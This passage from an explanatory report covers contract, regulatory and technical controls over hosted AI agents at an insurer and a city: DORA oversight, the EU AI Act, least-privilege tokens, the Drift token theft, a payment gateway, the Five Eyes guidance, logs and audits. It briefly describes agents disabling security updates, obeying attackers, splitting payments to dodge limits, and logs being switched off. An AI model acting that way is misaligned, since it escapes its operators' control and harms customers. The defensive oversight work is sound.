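
### Supervisors who can inspect the vendor

Besides regulating contracts, DORA lets European supervisors examine a few suppliers directly. On 18 November 2025, the authorities published their first list of these "critical" providers, which named 19 companies. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), they started from registers that financial firms had submitted, then assessed each supplier's importance to the financial system, which critical functions it supported and how easily firms could replace it. Suppliers could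 respond before the final decision.

The list includes AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*. IBM, Bloomberg, Accenture and several other consultancies and data companies are also on it. The rest include data-centre operators, telecoms companies and financial technology specialists, according to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*.

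OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list. Business Quarter reports that officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 indicated that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future, but gave no timetable. Marc Andries, who helps to lead the oversight work, said that AI companies had expressed interest in joining. DORA lets a supplier ask for designation, and a company that sells to banks may find it useful to tell them that a supervisor scrutinises it. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) notes that the authorities update the list every year and that some suppliers not on it may still meet the criteria.

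Each critical provider has a lead overseer, one of the three European authorities, which can demand information, investigate the company and inspect its premises. A bank's audit right covers the service it buys, while the overseer can examine the whole provider, including how it manages risks that affect all its financial customers. The overseer could compare what the provider told two banks about a fault and check whether the same weakness had caused incidents at both. No single bank has the right to see the information needed for these checks, and a vendor would have good reason to refuse to share it.

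The overseer has less power to make a provider change. It issues recommendations, which the provider can decline to follow if it explains why. It can impose fines mainly to make a provider cooperate, for example by handing over documents. These fines can reach 1% of average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. A company with annual sales of $36.5 billion could owe $1 million a day. If a provider ignores a serious recommendation, national supervisors can, as a last resort, order financial firms to suspend or end their use of the service. The customers would then bear much of the burden of the provider's refusal.

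Geography also limits the overseer's power. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reported that control over cloud providers could still be limited even though the list included some EU subsidiaries. DORA partly addresses this by letting financial firms keep using a critical provider from outside the EU only if it sets up a subsidiary there within a year, but the people who decide how a model works may remain in California.

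The UK has a similar scheme. Wraight (2026), in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, reports that the government had designated nine suppliers by 17 November and that three regulators jointly oversee them. British and EU authorities agreed in January to cooperate on this work.

None of this is likely to apply to the insurer's own vendor, because a company that sells claims agents to forty insurers is probably not important to the European financial system, even if it is important to those insurers. Even if the authorities designate the developer of the vendor's model, the insurer itself would still have to check the vendor's prompts, tools and stop function.

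### Basel and Singapore

The Basel Committee, which sets standards for bank supervisors around the world, takes a broader approach in its *Principles for the sound management of third-party risk* (2025), published on 10 December to replace 2005 guidance on outsourcing. The twelve principles cover a third-party relationship from the first risk assessment to termination, according to ORX's *BCBS third-party risk principles*. A&O Shearman's *BCBS principles for the sound management of third-party risk* (2025) adds that the board and senior management must oversee these arrangements, and that banks may apply the principles in proportion to their risks.

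The new principles cover third-party services more widely than the older rules on outsourcing did. This helps with agents, because a bank that rents one for a task it never handled itself might argue that it has outsourced nothing. BIS's *Sound management of third-party risk* explains that the principles also cover suppliers further down the chain and the danger of many banks depending on the same few companies.

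The principles bind banks only once national authorities put them into their own rules, and they contain little specifically about agents. Finextra's *Basel Committee opens call for comments on management of third party risks* describes the 2024 draft as deliberately technology-neutral, so that banks could apply it to AI even though it doesn't mention AI. The wording should therefore still apply as technology changes, but each bank has to work out how it applies to an agent.

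The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which supervises both banks and insurers, is more specific. It published draft guidelines on managing AI risk in November 2025 and took comments until 31 January 2026. The draft covers AI agents and AI bought from other companies. It would have firms keep an inventory of their AI, rate how much harm each use could do, and apply controls in proportion. MAS proposed giving firms 12 months to comply after it issues the final version, so a firm in Singapore should check whether that period has started.

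An earlier MAS review, published in December 2024, found that some banks were already testing bought-in AI themselves to make up for what vendors would not disclose, and preparing for it to fail or become unavailable. Some had updated their contracts to include performance guarantees, audit rights and notice when a supplier adds AI to an existing product. With that last clause, the insurer would have learned about the agent in its customer-records software.

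### Providers, deployers and the log

The EU's AI Act also applies outside finance, so it can cover the city as well as the insurer. It distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system and sells it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses the system in its work. With a hosted agent, the vendor is normally the provider and the buyer is the deployer. The heaviest duties on both apply only to "high-risk" systems.

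The insurer's claims agent is probably not high-risk under the EU AI Act. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness, and assessing risks and setting prices for life and health insurance, but not paying claims for property damage. The city's agent for pothole claims is probably not high-risk either. If the city used an agent to decide who gets housing benefit, that agent would be high-risk, because the list includes decisions about essential public benefits.

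For a high-risk system, Article 26 requires the deployer to:

- follow the provider's instructions for use
- assign competent people to oversee the system
- monitor how it works
- suspend its use and alert the provider and the authorities if it appears to endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights

Under the EU AI Act, the provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. This comes closer to a containment duty than anything in DORA's contract terms does, though the AI Act doesn't specify how fast the stop must work.

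Article 26 also requires deployers to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". If the city's benefits agent runs entirely in the vendor's cloud and the vendor offers only a dashboard with no exports, the city could argue that it controls no logs and so has none to keep. A city that bought a better product with full exports would have more work to do under the same rule.

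The records shouldn't be lost as a result, because the Act also requires the provider to keep the logs under its own control for at least six months. The vendor must also explain, where relevant, how a deployer can collect and interpret the logs. But Article 26 gives the city no general right to demand a copy of the logs the vendor holds. If a resident challenges a refusal after eight months, the vendor may have lawfully deleted the record, but the city may still owe the resident an explanation of the system's role in the decision.

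It is also unclear how much control is enough. A buyer that can read and delete a log in the vendor's cloud, as buyers can on Anthropic's service, would struggle to argue that it doesn't control the log. The safest course is to export the logs regularly and put a longer retention period in the contract, within the limits of data-protection law.

A buyer can also become the provider without meaning to. If the insurer set up a general-purpose agent to price health insurance, the system would become high-risk and the Act would treat the insurer as its provider. The original vendor would then have to cooperate and share necessary information, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. If the vendor had ruled them out, the insurer would have the provider's duties for software it cannot inspect. The insurer should read the vendor's list of prohibited uses before it changes what the agent does.

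These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Under the deal that the Parliament and Council reached in May on the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, they start on 2 December 2027 for the uses described here and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products. A three-year contract that the insurer or the city signs now will still be running when the duties begin, so it should already cover the logs.

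### Leverage or paperwork

Financial firms have had nearly two years to use DORA, and the evidence on whether it helps them is mixed. One sign that they have weak leverage over vendors is that someone asked the European authorities whether a vendor may charge a customer "merely for signing" an addendum with the terms DORA requires. The question suggests that at least one vendor wanted to charge for this. ESMA lists the question as rejected, so it remains unanswered.

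A firm's strongest threat against a vendor is to leave, but often it can't, and a contractual right to terminate has little force if the vendor knows that. *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) cites a European Central Bank (ECB) finding that 82% of the critical functions banks had outsourced to outside companies were difficult or impossible to move to another supplier. The figure describes the end of 2023, before DORA applied and before most banks used agents.

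Firms reported 3,383 major incidents in 2025, and 29% of them began with a failure at a third party. The ECB put the share at about one in five for cyber incidents at euro area banks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (2026). Only about 3% of the major incidents led to a reported recovery of money from anyone, but the data can't show whether suppliers rarely pay. About half of the incidents had no reported cost or cost less than €1,000, so there was little to recover. Another third of the entries on recoveries were unusable, and some firms had entered a date instead of an amount.

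The paperwork is a real burden for buyers. In the European authorities' 2024 trial of the register, only 6.5% of nearly 1,000 registers passed every data check, although many of the rest had only a few errors. The Brussels Times' *EU assesses crypto and cyber resilience laws amid calls for improvement* (2026) reports that participants at an EU meeting in October asked for changes to make the rules practical in daily work. The paperwork also burdens vendors, since a small company with forty insurers as customers may get forty questionnaires and forty audit requests about the same software.

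Standard wording could reduce the work for both sides. EIOPA has pointed firms to model clauses that the European Commission was preparing under another law, the Data Act. These were to cover exit, liability and changes a vendor makes on its own, among other subjects. They are voluntary and weren't written for DORA, but they would give the insurer something to propose on liability, where DORA offers no help.

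DORA probably gives the insurer the most leverage before it signs, while the vendor still wants the sale and the insurer can choose another product. The vendor will expect to discuss audits and service levels, because every other financial customer has to raise them. The insurer can use that discussion to ask for a five-minute deadline for suspending the agent and a higher liability cap if the vendor misses it. The law doesn't require either term, so an insurer that only works through the list in Article 30 will probably get neither.

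## Limiting what the agent can reach and do

The insurer can impose some limits without the vendor's agreement. It decides which credentials for its own systems the agent gets, what each one gives access to, and how much the agent can pay out in a day. These controls affect only requests from the vendor's cloud to the insurer's systems, so the contract has to cover everything else the agent does.

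### Keys that open little and expire soon

Under the principle of "least privilege," an account can do only what its task needs. The claims agent should have its own account in each system, not an employee's. Its mail key should open only the claims mailbox, and its database key should let it read policies but not change them. It needs no key to the bank, because it can request each payment through the insurer's own software.

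Giving keys a short life limits how long a thief can use a stolen one. If a key lasts an hour, a thief who finds it in a log the next day can't use it. But many online services use OAuth, a standard that lets one application use another without a password. OAuth often involves an access token, which opens the system for a limited time, and a refresh token, which obtains new access tokens. If the vendor stores both, a thief who steals them can keep renewing the access. Short lives protect the insurer better if its own system issues each token, and does so only while a claim is open.

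### The tokens stolen from Drift

In August 2025 a thief stole records from hundreds of companies by using access granted to Drift, an AI chat agent that companies place on their websites to talk to possible customers. Drift's owner, Salesloft, held OAuth tokens that connected the agent to those companies' systems, including Salesforce, a service for managing customer records. The thief took the tokens from Drift's cloud account and used them to copy the records directly. Clearer instructions or a safer model would not have helped, because the chat agent had not malfunctioned.

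Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of over 700 "potentially impacted" organisations. FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, omits "potentially" in its *Cybersecurity Alert*. Google's wording is safer, because the thief tried some companies without success. Nearly 40 organisations had publicly disclosed their involvement when CyberScoop published *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks*.

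The dates below come from Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), and Cloudflare (2025), one of the victims.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| March to June | The intruder gets into Salesloft's account on GitHub, where its developers keep code, and explores its systems. The intruder later enters Drift's cloud account and takes the tokens |
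| 8 to 18 August | The thief copies data from customers' Salesforce accounts |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke Drift's Salesforce tokens |
| 23 August | The two companies notify Cloudflare |
| 28 August | Google confirms that the thief also used Drift's email tokens. It revokes them and disables Drift's connection to Google Workspace |
| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline |
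| 16 September | Drift returns, with some connections still disabled |

Salesloft also replaced the central keys behind its other OAuth connections, which cancelled the tokens for those connections. Customers who had connected Drift to other software with API keys, which are long-lived passwords for programs, had to revoke those keys themselves.

Salesloft revoked the tokens after the thief had taken Cloudflare's data, so only a limit already in place could have protected it. The thief entered Cloudflare's Salesforce account on 12 August and exported the text of its support cases on 17 August, in just over three minutes. Salesloft revoked the tokens on 20 August, and Cloudflare heard about the theft on 23 August. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text and replaced them all, with no sign that anyone had misused them.

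Okta, an identity-software company, explains in *The Salesloft incident* (2025) that its Salesforce account accepted Drift's token only from approved network addresses. The thief's attempts came from other addresses and failed. Zscaler, another security company, had stopped using Drift in July, but its token was still active, and the thief used it to take customer data. Zscaler's security chief told CyberScoop that Salesloft had passed his company's security questionnaire.

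Okta sells identity products and is describing its own success, and comparing two companies is not a controlled experiment. Still, the mechanism is simple, and Okta's logs showed the failed attempts. Judging the other limits in the table requires more guesswork.

| Limit | Likely effect on the Drift theft |
|---|---|
| Accept the token only from the vendor's network addresses | Blocked the thief at Okta, but would not stop a thief who sent requests from inside the vendor's network |
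| Cancel the token when the buyer stops using the agent | Would have protected Zscaler |
| Let the token reach only the records the agent needs | Would have reduced what the thief could copy, such as old support cases |
| Limit how many records a token can export | Would have slowed Cloudflare's three-minute loss and could have triggered an alarm |
| Tie the token to the vendor's software with a cryptographic key | Would have made the token useless by itself, if both services supported this and the thief did not also have the key |
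| Give access tokens a short life | Little, because the thief also had refresh tokens |
| Limit spending or require approval for payments | None, because the thief copied data and moved no money |

To restrict access by network address, the vendor has to publish the addresses it uses, and the buyer's software has to support the restriction. Okta found that many online services don't support it. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* credits Salesloft with publishing Drift's addresses before the attack. The insurer should ask its vendor for a list of its addresses and for notice before the list changes.

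A similar theft followed in June 2026 at Klue, which sells market research software. *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* (Millward, 2026) reports that the attacker apparently got in with a credential that Klue had created for an abandoned prototype and never disabled. The attacker then obtained tokens for customers' Salesforce accounts. Although customers could not have found that credential, each could decide how much access its own token gave.

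### One payment through the insurer's gateway

A gateway is a program that receives every request from the agent and decides whether to carry it out. If the insurer builds its payment function as a custom tool, it already has a gateway for payments. The insurer can also route mail and policy lookups through the gateway, so that the vendor needs only one key and has no direct access to the systems behind it.

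Majid (2026), in *HGC*, proposes rules for such a gateway, called the Host Governance Contract. "Contract" here means an agreement between two pieces of software, not a legal document. The "host" is the side that grants permission and keeps the records. For a hosted agent, the host in this sense is the buyer's gateway, not the vendor. Majid illustrates the rules with a purchase order, and they work much the same way for a $900 carpet claim:

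1. The model, running in the vendor's cloud, requests the payment tool. The vendor's loop sends the gateway the claim number, the amount and the recipient's bank account.
2. The gateway checks that the request carries a current token for the claims agent and comes from one of the vendor's listed addresses.
3. It looks up the claim in the insurer's own records. If the policy has lapsed, someone has already paid the claim, or the bank account differs from the one on file, it refuses. This check would have stopped the mistaken carpet payment that the auditor found.
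4. It compares the amount with the agent's limits. Payments over $500 need a person's approval, so this one waits.
5. A claims handler sees the exact amount and recipient and approves them. If the agent then changes either, the approval no longer applies.
6. Just before paying, the gateway checks that nobody has withdrawn the approval or suspended the agent. It records that it has used its single permission to send this payment, then sends it with a bank credential that the vendor has never held.
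7. The gateway records the bank's reply and passes the result to the vendor's loop. If no reply comes, it records the outcome as unknown and blocks further payments on the claim until someone checks with the bank.

In step six, the gateway records the payment before making it. If it paid first and crashed before recording the payment, it might pay again after restarting. Recording first risks leaving a claim unpaid, but the insurer can correct that more easily than it can recover a duplicate payment. The block in step seven also stops an agent that abandons the first request and submits the same payment as a new one.

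Limits have to fit the normal volume of work. A maximum of $20,000 a day would have stopped the Saturday failure after 100 payments, or 50 minutes. But if the agent normally makes 333 payments a day, worth about $67,000, it would reach that maximum every working day, and staff would soon raise or remove the limit. The insurer could allow $20,000 on a weekend day and $80,000 on a working day. At 120 payments an hour, the same fault on a Tuesday would reach $80,000 in three hours and 20 minutes. Allowing only 60 payments an hour would double the time someone has to notice. The gateway should also limit the total paid on each claim, or the agent could avoid review by paying $900 on one claim in two parts.

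A buyer can rent some of these controls, but should check what they enforce. Majid reviewed the public documentation of several products. Amazon's AgentCore gateway can either block forbidden tool calls or log them and let them through. In OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent, one approval may cover a single command or a whole category of commands for a session. If an insurer switched products and carried over a record marked "approved", it could authorise far more than its staff had agreed to.

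### The Host Governance Contract

The contract has the host keep five linked records.

| Record | Content for the carpet claim |
|---|---|
| Runtime binding | Which vendor's software the insurer accepted, in which version, and for what work |
| Governed run | On whose authority the agent is working, and within what scope |
| Action revision | The exact payment requested, with a new revision if any important detail changes |
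| Decision | Whether to allow, refuse or wait, who or what decided, and under which policy |
| Execution record | What the gateway sent, and what it knows about the result |

Eight obligations, which Majid labels H1 to H8, govern how the host uses them:

- **H1:** identify the runtime and the work it may do before it starts.
- **H2:** treat the ability to use a tool as separate from permission to use it, and withhold any key or network route that would bypass the gateway.
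- **H3:** check standing authority separately from approval of a particular action, and never count an automated review as a person's.
- **H4:** tie each approval to one exact action.
- **H5:** send each approved action at most once.
- **H6:** treat a missing reply as an unknown result, and hold back any work that might repeat the action.
- **H7:** keep a protected history that links requests, decisions and results.
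- **H8:** define what happens to unfinished work when the buyer cancels a task, revokes permission or changes vendors.

These obligations protect the insurer only if every action they are meant to cover passes through the gateway, nobody can secretly alter or roll back the gateway's records, and those records survive a crash. A single forgotten key that lets the vendor reach the payment system directly would break the first condition.

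Majid argues that, under the assumptions, the agent can never authorise an action just by requesting it, an approval never covers an action that has since changed, and a restart never restores a permission already used. The arguments are proof sketches that have not been checked by computer. Majid proposes 13 tests but has not run them, and reports no working implementation or speed measurements. Many of the underlying ideas, such as passing every request through one checkpoint, are decades old and well understood, but nobody has shown how well this combination works with a real vendor's agent. The insurer could try two of the tests in a copy of its payment system, by changing the bank account after an approval and by cutting the connection just after a payment.

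Testing might also expose a drawback of the design, which is that by default one unknown result blocks every other controlled action in the same run. A lost reply from the bank delays one policyholder if the insurer treats each claim as a run, but it stops the whole day's claims if the insurer treats them as a single run.

### The Five Eyes guidance

A gateway makes an agent's payments safer, but some governments advise against giving agents work like this at all. In May 2026 cybersecurity agencies from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, published joint advice. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* recommends that organisations use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". It sorts the risks into five categories:

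- **Privilege.** The agent has more access than it needs, or someone steals its identity.
- **Design and configuration.** The system is badly set up, for example because it checks permissions once at the start and not at each request.
- **Behaviour.** The agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended, such as disabling security updates to avoid restarts, or follows an attacker's instructions.
- **Structure.** A fault spreads through connected agents and tools.
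- **Accountability.** Nobody can work out which component or decision caused the harm.

One of its invented scenarios resembles the insurer's position. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only when the agent starts work. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses, then alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent made every request. The insurer's gateway would limit such an attacker to payments that match a valid claim and stay within the daily maximum.

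The agencies recommend checking where each third-party component came from, keeping a register of trusted components, and allowing only approved versions of approved tools. They warn that an agent may choose a tool because its description is persuasive. Buyers of a hosted agent can apply this advice to tools they add themselves, but have to ask the vendor about the rest.

When deploying an agent, an organisation should start with little access and add more as the agent proves reliable. The insurer could begin with claims under $100 and raise the limit after checking a month of payments. The agent should stop and refer uncertain cases to a person, and it should be unable to alter its own logs. During operation, the agencies advise issuing credentials for high-impact actions only at the moment of use, limiting the resources the agent can use, and requiring a person's approval where mistakes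 would have serious consequences. The organisation, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. The agencies also want operators to monitor an agent's internal processes, which the insurer can do only as far as the vendor's records allow.

The guidance is based on the agencies' judgement and invented scenarios, and it includes no tests of how much each measure helps. Its advice on low-risk tasks is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the document, which describes approval by several agents and a person for "high stakes actions". An organisation that strictly followed the advice on low-risk tasks would seldom need such approval.

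Whether the claims agent counts as low-risk depends partly on the limits around it. One wrong payment of $200 does little damage, but an agent that can make 840 of them unchecked is not low-risk. A daily maximum reduces the financial risk but doesn't make the emails less sensitive. They may describe injuries or family circumstances, so on a cautious reading, the agent should not handle injury claims at all.

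### A schedule of permitted actions

The gateway enforces limits in software, and the contract should set out the same limits in words. GSA's clause leaves this to each buyer. The insurer could attach a schedule, a list of detailed terms at the back of the contract, along these lines:

1. The agent may use the claims mailbox, the policy database and the insurer's payment gateway, and no other system.
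2. It may read and answer claims emails, look up policies, and request payments of up to $1,000 per claim. It may do nothing else, even if a tool or key would allow it.
3. It must not change a policy or a policyholder's bank details, alter a log, approve its own requests, divide a payment to avoid a limit, or send a policyholder's information to anyone else.
4. The vendor will use the insurer's keys only from network addresses it has listed, and will delete them within 24 hours of the insurer's request.
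5. The vendor will keep the insurer's data, keys, agent memory and sessions separate from those of its other customers.
6. The agent may start only the kinds of sub-agent listed here. A sub-agent gets no more access than the agent that started it, its requests count towards the same limits, and its access ends when its task does.
7. Nobody may add a system, tool or permission, or raise a limit, without written consent from the insurer's named manager. A software update, a new default setting or another employee's click does not count as consent.
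8. The vendor may reduce the agent's access immediately for safety reasons, and must then tell the insurer.

A sub-agent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of its work. It may come from another supplier, so without item six the insurer's data could reach a company the insurer has never heard of. The insurer can't easily enforce this item, because requests from several sub-agents may all arrive at its gateway under one name. The Five Eyes agencies recommend giving every agent its own identity, which would let the gateway tell them apart. Majid's design covers one host and one runtime, with chains of agents left for later work.

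Item five also depends entirely on the vendor. The insurer can enforce most of the first two items itself, because the gateway will block a $1,200 payment regardless of why the agent attempted it.

A vendor cannot guarantee that a model will never attempt something forbidden, so it could fairly object to item three. It can promise that its software will block such attempts where the software is able to. The schedule could therefore require the vendor to report blocked attempts and treat completed ones as breaches, which could also trigger the higher liability cap.

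A vendor that serves forty insurers will also resist writing forty versions of its software, so the insurer will get agreement faster if its schedule uses settings the product already has. As with any negotiated promise, the schedule should state that it prevails over the vendor's standard terms.

### What the gateway cannot control

Once the agent has read a policyholder's email, the text is in the vendor's cloud, and the gateway cannot retrieve it, even if the insurer revokes every key. Majid acknowledges that the host cannot control what an approved provider later does with data it was allowed to receive. The insurer can, however, send less data. When the agent looks up a policy, the gateway could reply that the policy is active and covers water damage up to $5,000, and leave out the customer's date of birth and claims history. The contract should set out what the vendor may do with the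 data it receives.

The gateway cannot check agents that never send a request across the boundary. If the insurer turns on an agent inside its customer-records software, for example, both the agent and the records are in the supplier's cloud. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reports on flaws that let outsiders take customer data through agents in Salesforce's own product. Salesforce fixed the flaws in August. In such cases, the insurer can protect its data only by using the permission settings the supplier offers and choosing what to store in the software.

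Human approval fails when the person stops paying attention. If all 333 daily payments needed approval and each took a minute, one claims handler would spend five and a half hours a day on approvals and would probably soon approve nearly everything. If only payments over $500 needed approval, and there were 20 a day, the handler could spend five minutes on each and finish in under two hours. Majid notes that even a precise record of an approval cannot prevent a hurried decision or a misleading preview. The approval screen should therefore show facts from the insurer's own database, not the agent's account of why the claim is valid. The insurer could also add a few invented bad claims to the queue each week, set up so that approving one pays nobody. If the handler approves most of them, the insurer should lower the agent's limits until the review works.

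## Logs, audits and technical proof

The insurer's gateway records every payment it makes, but not the emails, prompts and model calls that led the agent to request it. Records of those are first stored on the vendor's machines, and if the contract only requires the vendor to "maintain appropriate logs", the vendor can decide what to keep. The contract should therefore list the events the vendor records, what each record contains and when the insurer gets its copy.

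### A log term with deadlines

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, propose a chain of records that runs from the source data through the decision to the action and its effect. Each stage has minimum fields, and every handoff between agents gets its own entry. The insurer could turn this idea into a term like the following:

1. The vendor will record the start and end of every session, every model call, every tool call (including failed and blocked ones), every approval, every safety-filter decision and every handoff to another agent.
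2. It will record every change to the agent's instructions, tools, permissions, model or logging settings, and who made it.
3. It will send each record within one minute to storage that the insurer controls. It will also send a "still running" message every minute, even when nothing has happened.
4. The vendor's account on that storage can add records but cannot change or delete them.
5. The vendor will number the records in each session and put in each one a fingerprint of the record before it.
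6. Records will follow a named version of a published format, with 30 days' notice before any change.
7. The vendor will keep its own copy for 90 days, or longer if the insurer asks during an investigation.
8. If records are missing or wrong, the vendor will tell the insurer within 24 hours of finding out, and say which ones.

The deadline in item three determines whether the insurer can use the log to help limit a loss or only to explain it afterward. The agent could make 2,880 payments, worth $576,000, before the insurer saw the first record if the vendor sent one file a day, but only two if the delay were one minute.

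A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code computed from a piece of data. Each record in the log stores the fingerprint of the record before it, so if someone edits record 17, it no longer matches the fingerprint in record 18. The vendor could still rewrite all the later records to match, but it couldn't change the copies the insurer already has.

The vendor's 90-day log retention would barely have covered the three months the auditor took to find the mistaken carpet payment. The insurer should keep its own copy of the logs for as long as a policyholder can bring a dispute, which may be years. If each claim produces 100 kilobytes of text, 10,000 claims a month add about one gigabyte a month, so storage costs little.

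### The record of the carpet payment

Suppose the agent paid $900 for the carpet before the insurer built its gateway. A useful record of that payment might look like this:

| Field | Value | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 September 2026, requested 10:14:07, completed 10:14:09 UTC | Whether the policy had already lapsed |
| Position | Session 5521, record 18 | Whether the records around it are missing |
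| Agent version | Claims agent 4.2 | Whether the mistake followed an update |
| Model requested, model that answered | Model A, August release, in both cases | Whether a different model answered |
| Instructions | Insurer's version 12, vendor's version 7, with fingerprints | Which text the agent had, and whether either party changed it |
| Inputs | Link to the claim email; policy lookup returned "lapsed 1 August" | Whether the agent had the right facts |
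| Safety filter | Checked the email, rated it low risk | Whether the vendor had a warning |
| Action | Pay $900 to the account ending 4417 for claim 80213 | What exactly the agent requested |
| Authority | Automatic under payment rule 3, no human approval | Who allowed the payment |
| Result | Bank accepted, with reference number | Whether the money left |
| Previous record | Fingerprint of record 17 | Whether anyone altered the log |

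This record rules out several explanations. The database returned the right answer, the expected model replied, and the filter raised no warning. Payment rule 3, which the insurer wrote, let the agent pay without review. The auditor still doesn't know why the model ignored the lapsed policy. If she has the full text of the email and both sets of instructions, she could run the claim 20 times in a test system, then remove a suspicious sentence from the email and run it 20 more times. If the agent pays 15 times with the sentence and never without it, the email is the likely cause. The test works only while the vendor offers the same version of the model.

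### OpenTelemetry's unfinished vocabulary

The insurer can take some of these field names from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for telemetry. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has separate fields for the agent's version, the conversation, the model requested and the model that answered. Its fields for running an agent don't cover who approved an action or under which rule, so the insurer would have to add those.

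The conventions are still in development, so field names may change. Boyu Wang reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026) that the project moved them to a separate repository in June and had not officially released them there by 21 August. OpenTelemetry also says existing tools should keep sending the older version by default. Two vendors could therefore truthfully claim to support the conventions and still send different field names, which is why item six calls for a named version.

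OpenTelemetry makes prompts, model outputs and instructions optional fields in its conventions, and warns that messages are likely to contain personal information. A vendor could follow the conventions and still send a log that leaves out the claim email, so the insurer has to specify which content it wants.

### Events the log never recorded

Numbering and fingerprints can reveal a deleted record, but not an event that the vendor's software never recorded. The insurer can check the log against its gateway's records for payments, but not for model calls. If the gateway made 333 payments on Tuesday and the vendor's log contains 331, two entries are missing.

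Microsoft 365 Copilot left entries out of its audit log, and Microsoft chose not to tell customers, which shows why a buyer needs the vendor to promise to report gaps. Korman writes in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* that he noticed the fault while testing a product that relied on the log. heise's *AI assistant* reports that Microsoft rated the fault "important", one level below "critical", the rating at which it had promised to publish cloud flaws. Another researcher had described the problem at a conference a year earlier. Item eight therefore applies to any missing record, however the vendor rates the fault.

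Item two covers logging settings because Datadog found that someone with permission to edit an agent in Microsoft's agent-building tool could have switched off the agent's conversation log without leaving a record of the change.

### What certificates and audits examine

Most buyers also rely on someone else's judgement of the vendor. The usual forms of assurance differ in what they examine and how often.

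| Form | What it examines | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | The vendor's own description of its practices | Before purchase, then often yearly |
| SOC 2 report | The vendor's security controls, either on one date (Type 1) or over a period (Type 2) | Usually yearly |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | How the vendor manages AI risks, including its policies, responsibilities and reviews | Every three years, with yearly checks between |
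| AIUC-1 certificate | The agent's code, settings and logs, and its response to hostile prompts | Yearly audit, quarterly technical tests |
| FedRAMP 20x reporting | Whether the vendor's security measures still work | On cycles the vendor documents, with quarterly check-ins |
| Pooled audit | Whatever a group of customers agrees to examine | As agreed |
| On-site audit | The vendor's systems, staff and records | Rarely, often after an incident |

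AIUC-1 is the standard behind the insurance that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) sells. The audit firm Sensiba says the standard requires testing with thousands of adversarial prompts before a vendor gets a certificate. Schellman, which audits companies against both AIUC-1 and ISO 42001, contrasts this testing with ISO 42001's focus on managing risk. Both firms earn fees from these audits. The Cloud Security Alliance explains that AIUC's own team helps the vendor fix gaps and then runs the technical tests before the certification audit. A buyer should therefore ask for the test results as well as the certificate.

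FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, is trying to replace occasional paperwork with regular automated checks. *Automating the RMF* (Teuscher, 2025), written by an industry participant in the pilot, argues that periodic manual review could not keep up with cloud software. FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment* requires providers to keep checking a set of security indicators. Its *Key Security Indicators* requires them to state which checks are automated and how often they run, or explain why this doesn't apply. For example, a program might confirm every hour that only named administrators can open customers' records.

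A vendor could have everything in the table and still run the agent that approved every claim one Saturday. Suppose its SOC 2 report covers the year to June, it passed an AIUC-1 test in July, and it changed the agent's model in August. That Saturday, in September, the hourly security checks would pass because the right people had the right permissions. The next AIUC-1 test would come in October and might not use the insurer's instructions. Auditors examine the vendor's controls or a sample of the agent's behaviour, so only a record made on the day can show what the agent did with the insurer's claims.

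Certificates still help the insurer decide how much to trust that record. A detailed log is weak evidence if any of the vendor's engineers can edit it, and a good SOC 2 examination may reveal that problem.

### Using an audit right

DORA can give financial firms in the EU strong audit rights, but a right to inspect "relevant records" is of little use until someone decides which records to ask for. To keep the vendor from influencing the sample, the insurer's auditor should choose payments from the gateway's records and ask for the complete log of each one.

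The sample has to be large enough to include rare faults. If the vendor's log lacks records for 1% of payments, a random sample of 25 payments has a 22% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. If the vendor can export the records automatically, checking 300 needn't take much longer than checking 25.

The auditor could also watch the vendor's staff suspend a test agent, and ask for a list of everyone who opened the insurer's data. The vendor's bills from its model supplier would show which models it paid for. She would probably learn less from a tour of the data centre, and a vendor that rents its servers may have no right to let her in.

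The contract should set out how audits will work. It could require ten working days' notice for a routine audit and one day's notice after a serious incident, and make the vendor pay for the audit if it finds a material breach. It should also require the vendor to preserve the relevant records from the moment it receives an audit request, and to obtain matching audit rights from its own suppliers.

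A pooled audit spreads the cost. If forty insurers that use the same vendor split an $80,000 audit, each pays $2,000, and the vendor deals with one team of auditors instead of forty. The audit will mostly cover what the insurers have in common, so each insurer would still have to check how the agent follows that insurer's instructions.

### Remote attestation, step by step

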